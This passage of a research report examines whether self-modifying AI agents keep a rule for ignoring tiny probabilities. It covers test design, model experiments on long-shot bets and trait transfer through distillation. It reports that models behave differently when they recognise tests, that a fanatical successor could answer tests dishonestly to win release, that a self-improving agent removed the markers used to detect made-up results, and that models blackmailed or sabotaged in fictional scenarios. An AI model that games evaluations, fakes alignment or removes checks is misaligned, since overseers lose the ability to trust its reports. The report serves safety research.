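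The growth is exponential because the agent discounts the future. A loss of d at step n counts as only γ^(n−1) × d at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of e can tolerate a loss of e/γ^(n−1) at step n. In the worst case that Tětek and colleagues construct, each policy installs the next one in a series, and the agent behaves perfectly for a long time and then earns nothing after that. By the agent's own standards at the start, this is only slightly worse than the best it could do, but anyone who cares about the distant future would consider it a disaster.

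The limits on the loss for the other three agents don't grow, because those agents still choose perfectly given what they believe and value. They won't install a successor that looks worse to them, and they are nearly right about what is worse. The loss can still be large. If γ is 0.99 and the agent's probabilities are wrong by 0.01 at each step, the limit is 99.5 out of 100 from the beginning, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

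Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and that no human can correct it.

### Which imperfection a damaged threshold resembles

A designer might set the threshold at the wrong number, while the agent applies it perfectly to whole policies. This is like an error in beliefs or utility, although the comparison is this report's own, since the model doesn't include thresholds. The agent has no motive to change the number, so the mistake passes from one generation to the next without growing.

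A builder that carelessly lets the threshold get damaged is more like an imperfect optimiser, because both accept successors with real faults that they consider too small to matter. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, γ is 0.99 and the agent's error e is 0.01. The agent installs a successor that stops earning anything if its first observation is one with probability 10^-4. The agent would then lose 99 units, but the expected loss is only 0.0099, so it is still within its error. The bug that turns off a threshold after a rare power failure works in the same way.

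A discounting builder can be more careless than an imperfect optimiser. An imperfect optimiser with an error of 0.01 accepts a fault only if the fault's probability times the loss it would cause is at most 0.01. If the model allowed losses of a trillion units, the optimiser would accept a fault that caused such a loss only if its probability were 10^-14 or less. A discounting builder with a threshold of one in a million accepts any fault with a probability below that threshold, however large the loss, unless other dangers have used up its allowance.

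The damage also builds up differently than in the model, where the exponential growth comes from giving less weight to later steps. A builder that ignores tiny probabilities might care about all times equally, but each new builder can ignore another risk of almost t that the rule will be lost. The chance that the rule has gone therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of generations, until it gets close to 1.

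Even an undamaged threshold may not count as a harmless error in beliefs. Treating a probability of 10^-7 as zero changes it by only 10^-7, which is tiny by the measure in the table. But the model, like Everitt and colleagues' proof, doesn't allow probabilities of zero, because such probabilities can leave a builder indifferent to disastrous faults in its successor. The model doesn't allow unlimited utility either, and without a limit an error of 10^-7 could lead to a loss of any size.

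## What tests and trained AI systems can show

If a builder writes its successor's program line by line, an inspector can look for the threshold in the code. Developers of most current AI systems instead train a neural network, adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right, and none of those numbers is labelled as the threshold. Evidence that such a successor ignores tiny probabilities has to come mainly from its choices, and most ordinary choices provide no such evidence.

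### Bets that separate the rules

In an example made for this report, three agents want to save lives. A fanatic maximises the expected number of lives saved. A discounter does the same but ignores probabilities below one in a million. A capped agent counts every probability but gives no value to lives saved beyond the first 100 million. When every chance is well above one in a million and every number of lives is well below 100 million, the threshold and the cap make almost no difference, so all three choose alike. A successor could therefore dispatch ambulances for years without revealing which kind of agent it was.

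Each bet in the table offers a choice between saving some lives for certain and taking a gamble that saves nobody if it fails.

| Bet | Certain option | Gamble | Fanatic | Discounter | Capped agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 life | 50% chance of 10 lives | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |
| 2 | 100 lives | 1 in 10 million chance of 100 billion | Gambles | Declines | Declines |
| 3 | 1 life | 1 in 10 million chance of 100 million | Gambles | Declines | Gambles |
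| 4 | 90 million lives | 50% chance of 100 billion | Gambles | Gambles | Declines |

Only the fanatic accepts Bet 2, a version of Pascal's mugging, so that bet doesn't distinguish the other two agents. The discounter declines because it ignores the chance. The capped agent counts the chance but values the prize at only 100 million lives, which makes the gamble worth 10 lives. A tester could leave out Bet 2, because Bets 3 and 4 are enough to identify all three agents. An agent with both a threshold and a cap would decline both of those bets.

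A tester who doesn't know the threshold can search for it by making the chance smaller and the prize larger, so that the gamble always saves ten times as many lives in expectation as the certain option. If the certain option saves 100 lives, the discounter and the capped agent both stop gambling when the chance falls to about one in a million. If it saves one life, the capped agent continues to about one in 100 million, but the discounter still stops at about one in a million because its threshold doesn't depend on the stakes.

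Whole-policy evaluation makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the tester offers bet 3 a hundred times, with an independent draw each time. A discounter that judges each decision separately declines every time, but one that judges its whole policy accepts every time, as the fanatic does, because the chance of winning at least once is about one in 100,000, which is above its threshold. The tester has to tell the successor whether the draws are independent, and even then the successor may be counting similar gambles it expects to face elsewhere.

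### How many clean tests are enough

If a successor fails at a rate f, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − f)^n. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the successor passes all n tests, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that a successor with a higher rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such series of tests.

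| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 quadrillion | 1 in a quadrillion |

At a million tests a second, the last row would take about 95 years.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the successor will meet. In the earlier example, a bug turns off the threshold after a rare kind of power failure, and tests that don't include such a failure would never reveal it. A low failure rate on randomly chosen bets is also weak evidence of how the successor would do against a swindler, who will reuse any wording that works.

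### Answers and conduct

Nobody can offer 100 billion lives, so bets 2 and 4 have to be hypothetical. Something like bet 3 could use real money. If a successor values money in proportion to the amount, a tester could offer it a choice between 10 cents and a ticket with a one in 10 million chance of $10 million. The ticket's expected prize is only $1, and an insurer could cover the risk of a win. Three million of these offers would cost $300,000 if the successor always took the 10 cents.

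A successor's answers to hypothetical bets may not match what it would do. A model trained on much of the internet has probably encountered the advice not to pay Pascal's mugger, and it can repeat that advice without following it elsewhere. A successor may also recognise that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses such a case. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on a test of misaligned behaviour, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested.

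A fanatical successor would have a motive to answer like a discounter. If passing the test led to its release, and release gave it even a tiny chance of an enormously valuable outcome, it would value that chance more than answering honestly.

Reading a model's written reasoning might expose this, but the method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers can also monitor what models do. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company does this during training and deployment, alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring shows how a model acts rather than how it answers questions, but it would help detect a threshold only if the model's work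 happened to include a choice like bet 3.

### How language models treat long shots

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a successor inherits a threshold for ignoring small probabilities. The closest evidence on how current systems treat unlikely payoffs comes from the St Petersburg coin-tossing game. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

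At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models gave finite bids, and the median across models was $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 gave finite bids and the median was $20. People also bid low, and so would an agent that ignores probabilities below some threshold. A bid of $10 fits a threshold of about one in 1,000, and $20 fits one slightly below one in a million.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value, and 25 did at temperature zero. An agent with a threshold of one in 1,000 would have bid the same in both versions, because it ignores everything after the tenth toss. An agent with a limit on utility low enough to produce a $10 bid would also have bid nearly the same in both. Most of the models seem to have calculated the expected value when it was finite and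 given a conventional small number when it wasn't. That number may have come from the prompt, which listed 10, 20 and 100 as example answers.

In another version, the models had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. At a temperature of zero, 15 of the 28 bid the upper limit of $100 a game, which would use up all the money, with less than a 2% chance of winning it back. By a calculation for this report, an agent that valued each dollar equally and clipped its utility at Monton's threshold of about one in a quadrillion would pay no more than about $58 a game. These bids are therefore some evidence against a threshold even that low, though a model could also have reached $100 by dividing 10,000 by 100.

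Huang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The bid went down in 25 of 48 comparisons, but 30 of 42 classifications of how the models responded to changes in the game stayed the same. A builder that trained its successor to make low bids could therefore get low bids without the successor adopting the rule that was supposed to produce them.

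Other experiments fit models of human choice to language models' answers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares language models with 360 people on the same gambles, using prospect theory, a psychological account in which people distort probabilities. One of its parameters, γ, describes this distortion. A γ of 1 means no distortion, and a higher γ means that small probabilities get too little weight. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) examines whether such parameters can describe language models consistently.

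Even a high γ would not show that a model has a threshold. The usual formulas shrink small probabilities without making any of them zero, so if value has no limit, a large enough prize can still outweigh a tiny chance of getting it. The gambles in such experiments are also often too ordinary to distinguish between the fanatic, the discounter and the capped agent. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses prizes of $100, $50 and nothing, with chances given as percentages. The three agents would agree about nearly all of these gambles.

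Experiments with larger stakes have to account for how models react to the size of the numbers. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes five commercial models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor shouldn't affect strategy, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions. A model that declined bet 4 might have a limit on utility, or it might just respond oddly to numbers in the billions. A tester could check by offering the same large number in a choice where all three agents should gamble, such as one life for certain or a 50% chance of 100 billion.

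The way a choice is worded also affects what an AI chooses, and *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that this effect varies from one scenario to another. A convincing test would therefore put the same probabilities into many scenarios and check whether the successor stops gambling at the same probability in each.

### Whether traits pass from one model to another

AI developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This practice, called distillation, is the closest common equivalent to a builder making a successor. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

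Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, they tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything other than numbers and separators, then train a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student's training data does not include the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student still names cats far more often than it did before training when asked for its favourite animal.

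*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes subliminal learning as occurring when the teacher and student start from the same initial network. An AI that built its successor by copying and retraining itself would meet this condition, but one that designed a new kind of network would not.

Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the network (a method called LoRA), but not when they retrained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% without one. A tester who used a different prompt could easily have missed the trait.

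A trait closer to an attitude to risk can pass between different kinds of network. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same teacher, one more willing than the other to accept a risk of harming people. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They used these answers to train students that had started from different networks than the teacher, then put the students in charge of imaginary operations where they could reach a goal only by accepting a stated risk of human harm.

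| Student | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

Part of the difference came from about 2% of positions in the text, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words or word fragments. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap fell from 28 percentage points to 20 for the first student and from 23 to 10 for the second. The words were innocuous, such as "how" and "rather", so a person reading the answers would be unlikely to notice anything. Later training to prefer safer answers made the students more careful but did not remove the influence of the harm-accepting teacher. The results were weaker with a second pair of teachers, and one student showed almost no difference between them.

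Other traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), students picked up their teachers' value preferences from training data that contained no opinion questions. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a teacher instructed to be evil generated unrelated data. As the amount of data increased, the student's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. The student remained about as likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so a test that measured only refusals would not have detected the change.

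Engels and Nanda traced two odd behaviours in Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the "teacher" model that had supplied Gemini's training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher answer them removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. They also draw the hopeful conclusion that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has it.

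These experiments make it plausible that a student would partly adopt its teacher's tendency to ignore tiny probabilities. But a threshold needs to be much more reliable than a tendency. Suppose a student learned to refuse Pascal's mugger 58.7% of the time, the best rate in the table. If its answers were independent, it would have a 93% chance of paying at least once in five encounters. The harm experiments also don't vary the probability of harm to find a point below which the student ignores it, so they can't show whether a student would inherit a specific threshold, such as one in a million.

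### When tests replace proof

The Gödel machine, described earlier, changes its program only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a practical version that replaces the proof with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, which edits its own code to create a new version. Each new version is tested on programming problems and added to an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Later versions can descend from any agent in the archive, though better agents are more likely to be chosen. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

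Every agent in the archive kept the ability to edit code, because the system discarded those that lost it. The system had no safeguard for properties that the tests left out. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests miss a desired property such as safety, self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation. They mention keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and stop the rest.

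Sakana AI, a company that took part in the project, reported a separate experiment that aimed to stop the agent from making up the results of tools it had not used. One version of the agent got a good score by removing a safeguard, the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results.

The agents could rewrite their tools and working methods but not the underlying language model, so the experiment didn't test whether a model's own attitude to small probabilities survives retraining. It is more relevant to a threshold outside the model, such as a check that rejects any plan whose success depends on a one-in-a-billion event. Programming problems would almost never trigger the check, so a version without it would score just as well, or slightly better if the check took time. Even a perfect score on 200 problems, the most that any version was tested on during the SWE-bench run,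 would be consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%.

Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the testing and selection process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some later systems let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A builder that relied on that procedure to preserve a threshold would have to protect the procedure as well.

### Which kind of training generalises

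A builder could train its successor directly on bets like those in the table. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested a similar approach on a different trait. They put Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without further training, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%.

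When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, with 85 million tokens (words or word fragments), brought it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of different material, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

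In another experiment, training on documents about those values and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement also survived further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That is encouraging for a builder that expects its successor to keep changing. But Kutasov and colleagues chose reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a trait would survive training for something unrelated, such as speed.

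If the same lessons apply to thresholds, a builder should teach its successor why to ignore tiny probabilities, perhaps by having it advise people who are tempted by long shots. The builder should also keep some bets out of the training, because a successor trained on bets 1 to 4 could learn only the answers to those four. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, which made the remaining problems harder to detect.

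It is uncertain how far even the better methods generalize. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities has to work in very different contexts. A successor that has learned to refuse a mugger who claims magical powers might still spend half of a research budget on an idea with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.
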